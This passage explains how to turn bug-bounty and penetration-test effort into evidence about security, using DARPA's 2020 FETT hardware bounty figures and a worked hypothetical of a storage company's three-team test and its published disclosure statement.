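DARPA, the American defence research agency, published useful figures on the effort that went into its first bug bounty, which ran from July to October 2020. It invited researchers to attack new processor designs meant to block common kinds of attack. According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 people spent over 13,000 hours on the task. The programme's page records ten successful attacks, which led DARPA to deploy and verify three fixes.

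DARPA's bounty produced about one success per 1,300 hours of work, worth $162,500 at $125 an hour. DARPA announced that the bounty "proves" the processors can thwart sophisticated attacks. IEEE Spectrum's headline, *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*, was more modest. Because DARPA published the hours and the successes, readers can judge for themselves whether "proves" is justified. They would also want to know how the hours were divided among targets and among people of different skill, because participants averaged only about 22 hours each.

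Suppose the storage company hires three teams for 1,000 hours each and estimates that, after allowing for overlap, they will do 2,000 hours of distinct work. An attack that takes 1,000 hours on average would then have an 86% chance of being found. The company is certain that capable people will try, and it puts the chance that the rules allow a successful attack and the chance that a success becomes public at 95% each. Multiplying these gives a d of 0.78 and a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. If nobody succeeds, the company could publish this statement:

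> From 1 March to 31 May, three teams working separately tried to read a customer's encrypted files. They had the source code for version 4.2 and full control of a test server, but did not succeed in 3,000 logged hours. They did find eight of ten flaws that an outside firm had planted in the test copy. Before the test, the company estimated that the test had a 78% chance of exposing an attack that takes specialists an average of 1,000 hours to find. On that estimate, someone who thought such an attack was 20% likely to exist should now think it about 5% likely, and someone who started at 50% should now be at about 18%. The test did not cover weak passwords, stolen devices, deception of customers or staff, or attacks that take much more work to find. The result applies only to version 4.2 and expires in one year. The company has published the rules, its estimates from before the test, the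 teams' logs and every report that the outside judge rejected.
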